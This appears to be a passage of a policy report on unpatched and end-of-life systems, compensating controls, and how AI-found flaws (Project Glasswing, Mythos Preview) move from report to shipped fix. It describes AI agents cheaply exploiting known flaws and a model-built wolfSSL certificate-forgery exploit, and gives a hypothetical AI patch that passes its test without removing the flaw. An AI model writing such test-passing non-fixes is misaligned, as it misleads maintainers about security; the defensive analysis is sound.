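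Such a flaw also stays useful to an attacker for longer. An exploit for a supported browser may stop working on most computers within weeks, while one for an abandoned router will work for years because the firmware never changes. This gives the attacker time to make the exploit reliable. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that relatively unskilled attackers can eventually exploit flaws discovered in unsupported products.

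Fixes for newer products can put older ones at greater risk. Makers reuse code from one model to the next, so an attacker who compares the old and new firmware of a supported router may find a flaw that also exists in its unsupported predecessor. The PHP fixes of October 2026 likewise drew attention to errors in versions that had passed end of life. A large effort to find and fix flaws in current software can therefore increase the danger to people who use old software.

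A newly discovered flaw adds the most risk when it exposes devices that were previously hard to attack. If attackers can already take over a router through one well-known flaw, a second flaw of the same kind makes little difference to its owner. But if all the known flaws in a router required remote administration to be on, owners who had switched it off would be fairly safe until someone found a flaw that worked without it. A device with its maker's last update installed may also have no publicly known flaws on the day support ends, but each later discovery makes it less safe even though the device itself hasn't changed.

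Deciding whether to publish a flaw in an unsupported device is difficult. A disclosure deadline has little purpose when no fix is coming, but publication can still prompt owners to act. In December 2025, CISA added a flaw in unsupported D-Link routers to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. However, households rarely read the catalogue, and attackers can use the same information. The case for an early warning is stronger if an AI model can find the flaw easily.

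Delaying a model's release by three months gives companies time to install fixes for supported software but does very little for owners of unsupported devices. In the router example, only 5% of the unsupported routers in use at the start of the delay would be out of use by the end, and other routers would have lost support in the meantime.

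## Protecting systems that stay unpatched

Some unpatched machines are hard or impossible to attack. The flawed code may never run, the owner may have switched off the feature that contains it, or a firewall may block the messages that would trigger it. Other machines hold nothing an attacker wants. If most unpatched machines are like this, the survival curves and the estimates for abandoned routers overstate the danger.

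Seemant Sehgal, whose company BreachLock sells security testing, argues in SC Media that when someone finds a flaw in a widely used application, an organisation cannot tell whether it is in danger until its staff have checked which version and configuration they run, whether an attacker could reach it, and what protections are in front of it. Each organisation has to make these checks for itself, even though researchers only have to find the flaw once.

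### How many flaws attackers use

Only a small share of published flaws turn up in known attacks. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a running tally of CVE records, add up to 100,928 flaws published in 2026 by 21 November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue by 27 November, of which 231 had CVE numbers from 2026. Those 231 are about one in 440 of the flaws published during the year.

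The true share is higher because the catalogue is incomplete. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) compares 1,513 flaws in CISA's catalogue with 4,599 in a similar list kept by the company VulnCheck. If the same ratio holds for this year's flaws, attackers have already used roughly one in 140, and they will use others later. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of how well security measures work, cites an estimate that attackers eventually exploit only about 5% of flaws.

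A flaw in a component may also be harmless in a particular product. Suppose a program uses a library only to resize photographs, and the flaw is in the library's code for reading an old video format. If the program never calls that code, nobody can trigger the flaw through it. Reachability analysis, as *FIKA* (2026) describes it, checks whether a program can reach the vulnerable functions in its dependencies.

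*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) tested this on 12 popular projects written in the programming language Go. Scanners had reported 121 flaws in them, but the analysis confirmed only 31. Go is an unusually easy case because its vulnerability database lists the functions each flaw affects. Most advisories for other languages don't list them, so someone has to check by hand.

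Insurance data suggest that unpatched machines add to a company's risk of attack, which weakens the objection that nearly all of them are harmless. The 2024 review found that patching speed was consistently the second-best predictor of security incidents. In one insurer's data, companies with a single unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim, and companies running end-of-life software were 3.69 times as likely. Companies that patch slowly probably neglect other precautions too, so missing patches may explain only part of these differences.

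### Why past attacks may be a poor guide

Attackers have ignored most flaws partly because writing exploits took skilled work. Suppose 200 machines still have a flaw and a criminal expects to make $50 from each. An exploit that costs $20,000 to develop would lose money, while one that costs $500 would make a profit of $9,500. Cheaper exploits could therefore endanger products that were once too rare to be worth attacking.

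In *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026), AI agents built a small web application around each of 603 known flaws and then attacked it. They triggered 67.8% of the flaws, at an average cost of $1.50 per flaw, including building the application. In 54% of cases, they also achieved something serious, such as stealing data or running code.

In this sample, flaws with a low predicted chance of exploitation were no harder to exploit than those with a high one. The success rate was 68.6% for flaws with less than a 0.1% predicted chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, and 62.5% for those with a chance of 10% or more. However, the agents had built the test applications so that an attack could succeed, without the logins or filters that the objection relies on. The experiment therefore shows that exploits are cheap to develop, but not that they would work against a well-protected server. It also excluded embedded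 systems and the memory errors common in them.

Many companies rank flaws using the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit each one. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined 1,226 flaws in the KEV catalogue and found that fewer than 20% had ever had a predicted chance above 50% before CISA listed them. Another 22.4% had no score before their exploitation became known. Accurate predictions can still give low scores to flaws that are later exploited. If 50,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of being exploited, attackers will exploit about 500 of them, and an owner who ignores every low-scoring flaw will ignore those 500 too.

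Years without a reported attack don't guarantee that an unpatched system is safe, either. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns of Six Exploited Flaws in Microsoft, Linux and Citrix* (2026) reports that CISA added flaws from 2015, 2019, 2021 and 2022 to its catalogue of exploited flaws on a single day in August. A fix for one of them, in Microsoft's SQL Server, had been available for seven years. In February, CISA had added a Microsoft flaw from 2008, according to Computer Weekly's *Flaws in Google and Microsoft products added to Cisa catalogue* (2026). *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that the listing date does not show when attacks began, so attackers may have used some of these flaws for years without the catalogue warning anyone who relied on it.

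So far, exploitation has grown more slowly than discovery. From August to late November 2026, CISA added 152 entries to its catalogue of known exploited flaws, up from 72 in the same period of 2025, while the number of published flaws more than tripled. CISA may still add some of the flaws published this autumn, so it is too early to say that attackers will not exploit those outside the catalogue.

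Making exploits easier to develop affects some parts of the objection more than others. It doesn't change whether a program can reach the flawed code. But owners now have much less reason for confidence in machines that have been safe only because attackers didn't bother with them.

### Keeping attackers away from the machine

An owner who cannot patch can use a compensating control, a measure that makes the flaw harder to exploit without removing it. The simplest is to take the machine off the public internet, so outsiders cannot send it anything directly. This works only if nobody needs to reach the machine from outside, or if those who do can use a safer route. It fails when an intruder is already on the internal network, or when a contractor reconnects the machine for convenience and forgets to disconnect it.

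Reducing the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can try to reach or use, has the best evidence of any control. In the 2024 review, an organisation's attack surface was the strongest predictor of incidents. The insurance broker Marsh found that companies that hardened their systems, for instance by switching off services they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to file a claim, compared with 2.92 times for the next most effective measure in its study.

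Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) gives newer figures from the insurer Coalition, which covers more than 100,000 policyholders. A virtual private network (VPN) connects remote staff to the office, and policyholders whose VPN login page was open to the internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident. Those with exposed remote-desktop software, which lets someone control a computer from elsewhere, were three to eight times as likely to have one.

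None of these studies was a randomised trial. A large company is more likely both to run a VPN and to attract criminals, so closing the login page might reduce its risk by less than the ratios suggest. One study in the review found that the number of internet addresses and domains a web-hosting company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and that dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

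Network segmentation divides an internal network into parts and limits the traffic between them. For example, a hospital could let an old MRI scanner exchange data only with the server that stores its images. An infected laptop in the accounts office could then no longer reach the scanner. Staff have to know which connections the scanner needs and maintain the rules. The protection weakens as people add exceptions, and it fails if an attacker takes over the image server, which can still contact the scanner.

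A one-way gateway is stricter, because its hardware can send data in only one direction, for example with a light transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. A waterworks could use one to send tank readings to its office, and nobody could send a command back over that link. The waterworks would also lose remote control and remote support over the link. Staff would have to bring in updates some other way, often on a USB stick, which can carry malware. An attacker could also bypass the gateway through a forgotten maintenance modem.

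Security experts recommend both barriers, but *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* does not report a separate measured effect for either. The lack of a measured effect is weak evidence against them, because many of the paper's studies scanned companies from the internet, where internal barriers are hard to see. After WannaCry, NHS Digital said that well-managed firewalls would have protected hospitals from the attack. This supports blocking traffic in this way, although it is an opinion formed in hindsight.

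### Blocking the attack itself

"Virtual patching" means putting a filter in front of a vulnerable system to block attacks on a known flaw. Cloudflare did this for its customers' websites after PHP2Shell. An owner can often add a filter rule within hours, without restarting the system, but someone first has to know what the attack looks like, and all traffic has to pass through the filter in a form it can inspect.

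Equifax's filter rules blocked many attacks on Struts but probably couldn't inspect the thieves' encrypted traffic. Attackers can also reword an attack until it no longer matches a rule, and could use an AI model to try many versions with little effort. The closest measured result in the 2024 review is Marsh's finding that intrusion detection and prevention systems had middling effectiveness. These systems do much more than virtual patching, so the finding is only a rough guide to how well virtual patching works.

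A filter is harder to evade if it lists what to allow instead of what to block. If an office computer only needs to read a tank level from a controller, a filter can let "read" messages through and reject every "write" message. The owner doesn't need to know about any particular flaw, and the rule also protects a controller that executes any command it receives. But the rule can't stop an attack hidden in a permitted message, and engineers still need a way to send legitimate changes.

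Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. It stops attackers who have only a stolen password, and it can keep them away from flaws that are reachable only after login. In a Microsoft study covered by the review, it cut an individual account's risk of takeover by 99%. When Marsh compared companies instead of accounts, multi-factor authentication had the smallest effect of 11 measures, with a figure of 1.44. One explanation is that companies don't use it on all their accounts and systems.

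Multi-factor authentication offers little protection when the flaw is in the login system itself. In 2023, CISA warned that attackers were using CitrixBleed, a flaw in Citrix's remote-access gateways, to take over the sessions of people who had already logged in. The attackers needed neither a password nor a second factor.

Runtime memory protection changes where a program keeps its code and data in memory, so that an exploit written for one arrangement fails on another. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine about equipment with no remaining supplier recommends this protection because it doesn't require source code. The article cites Google's finding that about 70% of the serious flaws in its Chromium browser code were memory errors. Even perfect memory protection would not stop exploits of the other 30%, or of the Struts and Log4j flaws, which were not memory errors.

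An attacker may get around the protection by using a second flaw to learn the new arrangement. A failed attack can still crash the program, which could be dangerous on a drug pump. The article says owners can protect certified equipment without having it recertified, but it reports no measured effect. A hospital that must wait for the maker before installing an ordinary update may not be free to alter the pump's software either.

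### Catching an intruder in time

Monitoring is meant to limit the damage from a flaw that stays unpatched. Software or staff watch for unusual activity, then disconnect the affected machine before the intruder can reach others. This works only if someone is available to act and the machine can be disconnected safely. A hospital can disconnect an office computer at once, but disconnecting the controller of a chemical process might stop the process halfway.

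According to At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the insurer's own insurance claims, 60% of the ransomware group Akira's victims had leading endpoint detection tools, which watch each computer for signs of attack. The only victims who avoided having all their systems encrypted had both such a tool and a team watching its alerts around the clock. At-Bay adds on its website that two thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or at weekends, which would explain why the team mattered.

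At-Bay, which sells this kind of monitoring, says that none of its customers for the service filed an Akira claim in 2025. The strength of this evidence depends on how many monitoring customers At-Bay had. If one company in 500 normally filed such a claim, 500 customers would have about a 37% chance of filing none even if the service did nothing. Marsh's figure of 2.23 for endpoint monitoring is better evidence that monitoring helps, though it too is only a correlation.

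A fast response helps less if the harm happens in the first few minutes. An intruder who steals a small file of passwords may be finished before anyone reads the alert. Many cameras, scanners and controllers also can't run endpoint tools, so their owners have to watch the network traffic around them instead.

### Why edge devices are the hard case

Firewalls and VPN gateways have to accept traffic from the internet, so the owner can't hide them completely. They also often carry out the other protections. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that one appliance typically serves as both VPN and firewall. It may also separate the office network from the old scanner, filter attacks and check logins. An attacker who takes it over may be able to switch off several of these protections at once.

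Counting the layers of defence around an unpatched system can overstate its protection if the layers share a weakness. If a filter and a monitoring team each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. But if they rely on the same firewall, an intruder who controls it may get past them both.

Owners usually can't install endpoint tools or memory protection on a sealed appliance. If the appliance is a firewall, they could put a second firewall in front of it, but the second one would need patches too.

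The insurer At-Bay found that VPNs were the entry point in 73% of its ransomware claims in 2025, up from 38% in 2023, and that one claim in three began with a SonicWall device. These figures include attacks that used stolen passwords as well as those that exploited unpatched flaws. Coalition, another insurer, attributes 38% of ransomware incidents across all kinds of technology to software exploits and 27% to compromised credentials.

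At-Bay advises companies to move to a cloud service for remote access, which makes the provider responsible for patching the equipment that faces the internet. The company still depends on the provider's security, but it no longer has to find time to update its own gateway. A company that has to keep its appliance for now can at least block access to the settings page from the internet and turn off unused functions.

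### Which unpatched systems count as protected

An owner can reasonably count an unpatched system as protected if a specific barrier stops the attack and a recent test shows that the barrier works. A policy document is not enough. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* concludes that how an organisation runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. The table applies this standard to some common cases.

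| Unpatched system | Can it count as protected? | Evidence the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Program with a flawed component it never calls | Yes, against that flaw | Reachability analysis of the exact version in use, repeated after updates |
| Hospital scanner on a separate network segment | Yes, while the few machines that can contact it are secure | Failed connection attempts from elsewhere on the network, and patch records for the permitted machines |
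| Controller behind a one-way gateway | Yes, against attacks from outside the plant | A physical search for other ways in, and checks on USB sticks and visiting laptops |
| Website behind a filter | Only until the owner can install the fix | Tests with several forms of the attack, including encrypted ones |
| End-of-life firewall or VPN gateway open to the internet | No | Proof that the owner has replaced or disconnected it |
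| Machine missing from the inventory | No | The owner has to find it first |

The evidence goes out of date, because a new flaw may be in a part of the program that does run, and a technician may open a connection that was closed in last month's test. An owner would need to repeat the tests after each major change, preferably with testers who did not build the barrier.

Households can rarely produce such evidence. A camera behind a well-maintained home router may be fairly safe because the router normally blocks connections from outside. But many devices can automatically set the router to let some connections through, and the owner may not know whether the camera has done this. If the manufacturer no longer supports the router, it isn't safe to assume that either device is protected.

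## AI-found flaws, from report to shipped fix

Firewalls and filters can protect a machine while its owner waits for a fix. How long the owner waits depends first on the software's makers, who now receive far more reports because AI models have made flaws much easier to find. The most detailed public record of what happens to these reports comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026.

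Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. The model is much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting flaws. The partners, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, scanned their own software, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

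The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had fixed, but for open-source software it publishes counts for each stage between discovery and patch.

### The open-source figures in May

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Possible flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 | 27% of all possible flaws |
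| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 | 28% of the 6,202 |
| Checked and found to be real | 1,587 | 91% of the 1,752 |
| Checked and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62% of the 1,752 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | not a subset of the row above |
| Reported high or critical flaws with a patch | 75 | 14% of the 530 |

Some of the 530 reported flaws are not among the 1,094 confirmed ones because some maintainers asked Anthropic to send findings without checking them first. Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked findings. The model rated 175 of these high or critical, and the 530 appear to include those 175. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity.

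Maintainers had therefore patched about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them, but a much smaller share of all the serious flaws the model had found. If 62% of the 6,202 were real and serious, as in the checked sample, maintainers had patched about 2% of nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

Across all severities, 1,596 flaws had been reported to 281 projects by the same day, and 97 of them had a patch, according to Anthropic's dashboard as quoted in a message on the Openwall security mailing list (2026). That is 6%, compared with 14% for serious flaws. Maintainers probably dealt with the worst flaws first. Most of the less serious reports were also unchecked, so some may have described nothing that needed a patch.

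### Why so few had a patch

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers were still early in the 90-day repair period that applied at the time. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may have missed those fixes when it searched for them with Claude. Anthropic also acknowledged that maintainers already had more work than they could handle.

It added that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. This average leaves out flaws that had no patch yet, like a patching survey that leaves out unpatched servers. With 455 of the 530 flaws still open, the final average will almost certainly be much longer.

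In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called it weird that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. As a partial answer, it publishes a hash of each finding, a code computed from the report's text. Once the report is out, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed, but this doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

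By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects, according to the dashboard's newest figures (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had patched 629 of those flaws, or 12%. The comparable figure for May is 6%, as opposed to the 14% that covered only serious flaws. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports by November, so they knew about at least 3,006 flaws that still had no known patch.

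The 90-day period no longer explains the low number, because by November every report sent before 22 May was at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 reports, 61% of the reports would still have no known patch. Some of the 1,596 will have been mistakes or duplicates, so the share of real flaws left open may be smaller. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that several totals fell between October and November because Anthropic removed many duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn.

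Anthropic may still be missing some unannounced patches. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's records around the start of September and found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but only 202 in the detailed ledger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which can happen when reports wait a long time to be checked.

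Maintainers may also have good reasons to leave some reports for later. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Garrity notes that Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability.

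Outside firms had judged 94% of checked findings to be real by November, and five findings are too few to contradict that figure. But the 94% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers would decline to fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach. Fewer findings therefore need a new patch than are technically correct.

### A corrected library in uncorrected devices

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it. One flaw it counts as patched was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use.

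When a device connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a signed document confirming that the site belongs to the bank. The signature covers a digest, a short code computed from the certificate's contents. wolfSSL did not check that the digest was long enough, and a shorter digest makes forgery easier. Mythos Preview built an exploit that could forge certificates, which would let an attacker run a fake banking site that looked genuine to the device.

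The maintainers fixed the library in about nine days. MITRE's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026) shows that they reserved a CVE number on 30 March, and an announcement on the Openwall mailing list (2026) dates the corrected version, 5.9.1, to 8 April. Measured by corrected code, this was a success.

As with Log4j, the owner of a router that contains wolfSSL usually has to wait for the router's maker to ship firmware with version 5.9.1. BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices* warns that older or unsupported devices may never get the fix, and advises owners to isolate them. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't show how many devices have the new version.

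The danger is smaller than "billions of devices" suggests. The flaw affects only copies of wolfSSL that check certificates and have certain combinations of signature types switched on. An attacker also has to make the device connect to the fake site. In its 21 April assessment, included in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), CISA recorded no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack, although it rated the technical impact as total. Many owners still can't tell whether their device is affected, because the maker chose the settings when it built the firmware.

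### Better results at large companies

Large software companies seem to have coped better than open-source maintainers. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied 13 organisations with early access to Mythos: Glasswing's 12 launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM.

Disclosures by firms with access to Mythos might have risen in 2026 even without it, for instance because other AI tools had improved. Mosk therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms that had access with the change at firms that didn't. If disclosures doubled at firms with access and stayed level at the others, Mosk would attribute the doubling to access. This is valid only if disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups.

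The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models throughout the study. From October 2025 to September 2026, disclosures by the Glasswing firms grew about 120% more than those of the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, compared with an earlier average of 29. When Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect, which suggests that disclosures in the two groups had not already been growing at different rates.

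The Chinese firms are smaller, however, and follow stricter national rules on disclosure. Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, but only up to May, because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. This comparison put the extra growth at about 40%, with less certainty. It covers only the first two months after the launch, so it isn't necessarily a better guide to the full effect. The evidence that there was extra growth is stronger than the evidence for how much.

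Disclosures of flaws that could do a lot of damage also rose about two and a half times relative to the Chinese firms. The average Glasswing firm credited its own staff with about 32 flaws a month, up from four. Mosk notes that Epoch AI found a similar spike in its separate count of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations.

### Did repairs slow down?

Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries had delayed repairs. He used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and notes when it reported each flaw. The Glasswing firms seem to have become slightly faster at fixing flaws compared with other makers, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, whose security teams did not have Mythos, still took a median of one day to ship fixes for flaws in the Glasswing firms' software.

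Patching as fast as before can still be slow, since even before they had access, the Glasswing firms repaired only 28% of the flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative within 90 days. Mosk's estimate of the change in this share is also too imprecise to rule out a large fall. More fundamentally, the test includes only flaws that makers have both fixed and disclosed, so it omits any report that a company has left untouched since April.

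Mosk also measured the share of flaws that attackers exploited before publication or within a month after it. For the Glasswing firms, this share was 1.4% before the launch, and it then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk calls the fall "suggestive" because only 13 firms had access, which may make the estimates look more precise than they are. The result also varies with the comparison group and the number of months.

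The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. If attackers exploit 7 of a company's 500 published flaws, the share is 1.4%. If the company then publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers still exploit 7, the share falls to 0.7%, although customers face as many exploited flaws as before. The number of exploited flaws did not change measurably in Mosk's comparison with the large non-Chinese firms. His data rule out a doubling, but not a moderate rise or fall.

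This is still good news for defenders, since publishing many more flaws did not lead to an obvious wave of attacks using them. But it doesn't yet show that the firms removed flaws attackers would otherwise have used. Most of the exploits attackers used in mid-2026 probably predate the launch, so any such benefit would appear later.

The study's most important limit for a release decision is that Mosk does not observe whether anyone installed the fixes. He says his results are evidence about disclosure and makers' fixes and do not measure the security of software in use.

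### Why both accounts can be right

Mosk's companies have paid security teams and control their own code, while many of the maintainers in Anthropic's open-source figures are volunteers. A company can also move engineers from new features to security work for a few months, which a project with two volunteers can't do.

Anthropic's open-source figures cover every report and show how many have led to a patch, while Mosk's cover only flaws that became public, usually when the maker shipped a fix. Suppose a company receives 30 reports a month and fixes each within 60 days. It then gets an AI model, and reports rise to 200 a month. It hires more engineers and fixes the 65 worst of each month's flaws within 60 days, leaving the rest. Its disclosures have more than doubled and the repair time for disclosed flaws is unchanged, but its backlog grows by 135 flaws a month.

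Something like this may be happening at the Glasswing firms. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13, while Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first month. The gap doesn't directly measure the firms' backlog, because there were about 50 partners and a company can fix a flaw in its own cloud service without publishing a CVE record, since customers have nothing to install. But Mosk suggests that a shortage of repair capacity may be delaying fixes for flaws that nobody outside the companies can see.

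Smaller software makers may get more reports even if nobody scans their code with Mythos. According to Mosk, outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in software from other non-Chinese makers. They seem to have moved away from code where they had to compete with the model. This helps secure neglected software if its makers have time to fix the flaws.

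### When a backlog grows

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, describes this problem with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. A backlog grows when flaws that need action arrive faster than the organisation can repair them. If *U* is the number of hidden flaws, *λ* the fraction that people would normally find each week, *k* the factor by which AI speeds up discovery, *θ* the fraction of findings that need action, and *μ* the number of repairs the organisation can make each week, the backlog stays under control if

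*θ · k · λ · U* < *μ*

Suppose a company's software has 1,000 hidden flaws. Its staff normally find 1% of them a week, half of those need repair, and the company can repair 12 a week. Without AI, 5 newly found flaws need repair each week, so the company keeps up. It could keep up with discovery up to 2.4 times as fast, which would require 12 repairs a week. If AI makes discovery eight times as fast, 40 flaws need repair in the first week and the company falls behind by 28.

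This can't continue indefinitely, because the model is running out of old flaws to find. If developers add 10 new flaws a week, discovery slows towards 10 a week, 5 of which need action, and the company can catch up. The table gives approximate results for this example if the team works at full capacity until it clears the backlog.

| Repairs per week | Largest backlog | Backlog cleared |
|---|---|---|
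| 12 | 209 flaws, in week 20 | week 62 |
| 24 | 55 flaws, in week 8 | week 17 |

Doubling the repair rate cuts the largest backlog by almost three quarters because the team keeps up with more of the initial surge. If developers instead added 30 flaws a week, perhaps because they used AI to write more code, 15 a week would eventually need action. A company that could repair only 12 a week would never catch up.

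The open-source reports look like the early part of such a surge. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's total of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day, while known patches rose by about three a day. The number of reports without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458. The real backlog is smaller, because some patches were missed and some reports were invalid. It must still have grown unless fewer than about one in six of the new reports needed a patch that Anthropic would have noticed. These figures combine hundreds of projects, some of which may have kept up easily.

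Faghani also simulated attacks spreading through a network of 260 systems, a few of which had many connections. In the paper's table for eightfold discovery, doubling repair capacity left less risk than segmentation did. The risk measure, which weights compromised systems by their importance, was 0.657 with doubled repair capacity and 0.828 with segmentation. Using both gave 0.623, only slightly better than doubled repair alone. These results are the opposite of the abstract's claim that, in networks of this kind, segmentation can limit the spread of an attack more effectively than faster repair alone.

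The table isn't strong evidence for choosing repair over segmentation either. Faghani invented the network and its parameters, did not calibrate them to a real organisation, and describes the results as a qualitative check on how the model behaves. He also assumed that segmentation reduces each connection's strength by 60%, and a larger reduction might change the ranking.

Researchers could estimate such parameters from real records. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) fitted a queueing model to open-source bug reports and several years of security tickets from a logistics company. It used each case's opening and closing dates to estimate how many staff were working on repairs, with a reported accuracy of 91–96%. It found that cases arrive in bursts and a few take extremely long to resolve, so a company whose average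 capacity looks sufficient can still build up long backlogs. A similar analysis of software makers could show how many extra reports they can handle.

### Fixes written by AI

AI models can also write fixes, which could raise repair capacity. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final round ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems had to work without human help on open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11 of them.

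Developers have since applied such systems to software in everyday use. Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, each reviewed by human researchers before submission. Anthropic says businesses using its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with its Claude Opus 4.7 model in the tool's first three weeks. It attributes much of the difference from the open-source figures to these companies fixing their own code. But Anthropic doesn't report how serious the flaws were or how many fixes later failed.

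A commenter on Schneier's post relays another blogger's question about why Anthropic doesn't attach a patch to every report. A patch would save the maintainer some writing, but the maintainer would still have to understand it, check that it doesn't break other people's programs, and maintain the changed code for years. The PHP maintainers, for example, struggled to find a fix that wouldn't break existing extensions.

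A patch can also pass its tests without removing the flaw. Suppose a program crashes on an image file whose listed width is 70,000 pixels because it reserves too little memory. An AI model might add a rule that rejects images wider than 69,999 pixels. The test file would no longer crash the program, but an image 69,000 pixels wide might. A better patch would calculate how much memory each image needs.

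People make such mistakes too. Log4j's maintainers needed several releases to fix Log4Shell and related problems. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) found that about 7% of security fixes in open-source projects did not completely remove the flaw and nearly 5% caused other problems. The study predates AI-written fixes, so it can't show whether AI does better or worse. At that 7% rate, about 44 of the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard would be incomplete.

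AI could help catch incomplete fixes, because a model that can write an exploit can also try variations of it against the patched program. Ideally, people who didn't write the patch would run this test, using a different model. A maker that skips the test to meet a shorter deadline may have to ship a second fix, which every customer would then have to install.

### Steps that still wait for people

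AI has sped up finding flaws more than confirming or fixing them. It can help confirm a flaw by producing a working exploit, and it can help write and test a fix, but people still do much of the checking. By November, Anthropic's outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 possible flaws, and Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report them.

Makers also decide when to release fixes. According to The Next Web, Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly patches. If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day, the change cuts the average wait for the next release from about 45 days to 15. Other makers could do the same without AI, although their customers would have to install updates more often.

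Anthropic says that "patched software is being rolled out much more quickly", and cites Oracle's faster repairs and a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches. These examples show that software makers are shipping more fixes, but not that customers install them sooner. A customer who has to test five times as many changes may take longer.

Speeding up the early steps has a limited effect when most of the delay comes later. Suppose it takes 14 days to confirm a flaw in a library like wolfSSL, 14 to fix it, 90 for a router maker to ship new firmware and 60 for an owner to install it, a total of 178 days. If AI cuts each of the first two steps to one day, the total falls to 152 days, about 15% less. AI could also help the router maker test its firmware, and a router that updates itself might need only a day or two for the last step. But if the library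 is in a controller at a plant that stops once a year, the fix still has to wait for the next shutdown.

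## How soon a published fix is followed by attacks

The damage from slow patching depends on how soon attackers get a working exploit. A plant can install a fix 14 months late without harm if nobody attacks the flaw in the meantime, but a website may be attacked before it installs a fix, even if that takes less than two days. AI models could help attackers get working exploits sooner.

### The exposure window

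A system's exposure window is the time during which a working attack exists and the system still lacks the fix. If *I* is the day the owner installs the fix and *A* is the day a working attack first exists, the window is

*W* = max(0, *I* − *A*)

Suppose fixes for a company's mail server and firewall are both published on day 0, and the company installs them on day 20, a patch lag of 20 days for each. Attackers first have a working exploit for the mail server on day 15, so it is exposed for 5 days. They had one for the firewall 10 days before the fix was published, so the firewall is exposed for 30 days. If the company had installed both fixes on day 10, the mail server would not have been exposed at all, but the firewall would still have been exposed for 20 days.

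Researchers rarely know *A*, the date an exploit first works, because attackers don't announce it. They use the first recorded attack instead, which usually comes later. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), which formally defines such intervals, treats the publication of an exploit as a separate date because a published demonstration doesn't show that anyone has used it. The paper also notes that a lack of recorded attacks doesn't show that none occurred. Exposure windows calculated from recorded attacks are therefore probably too short.

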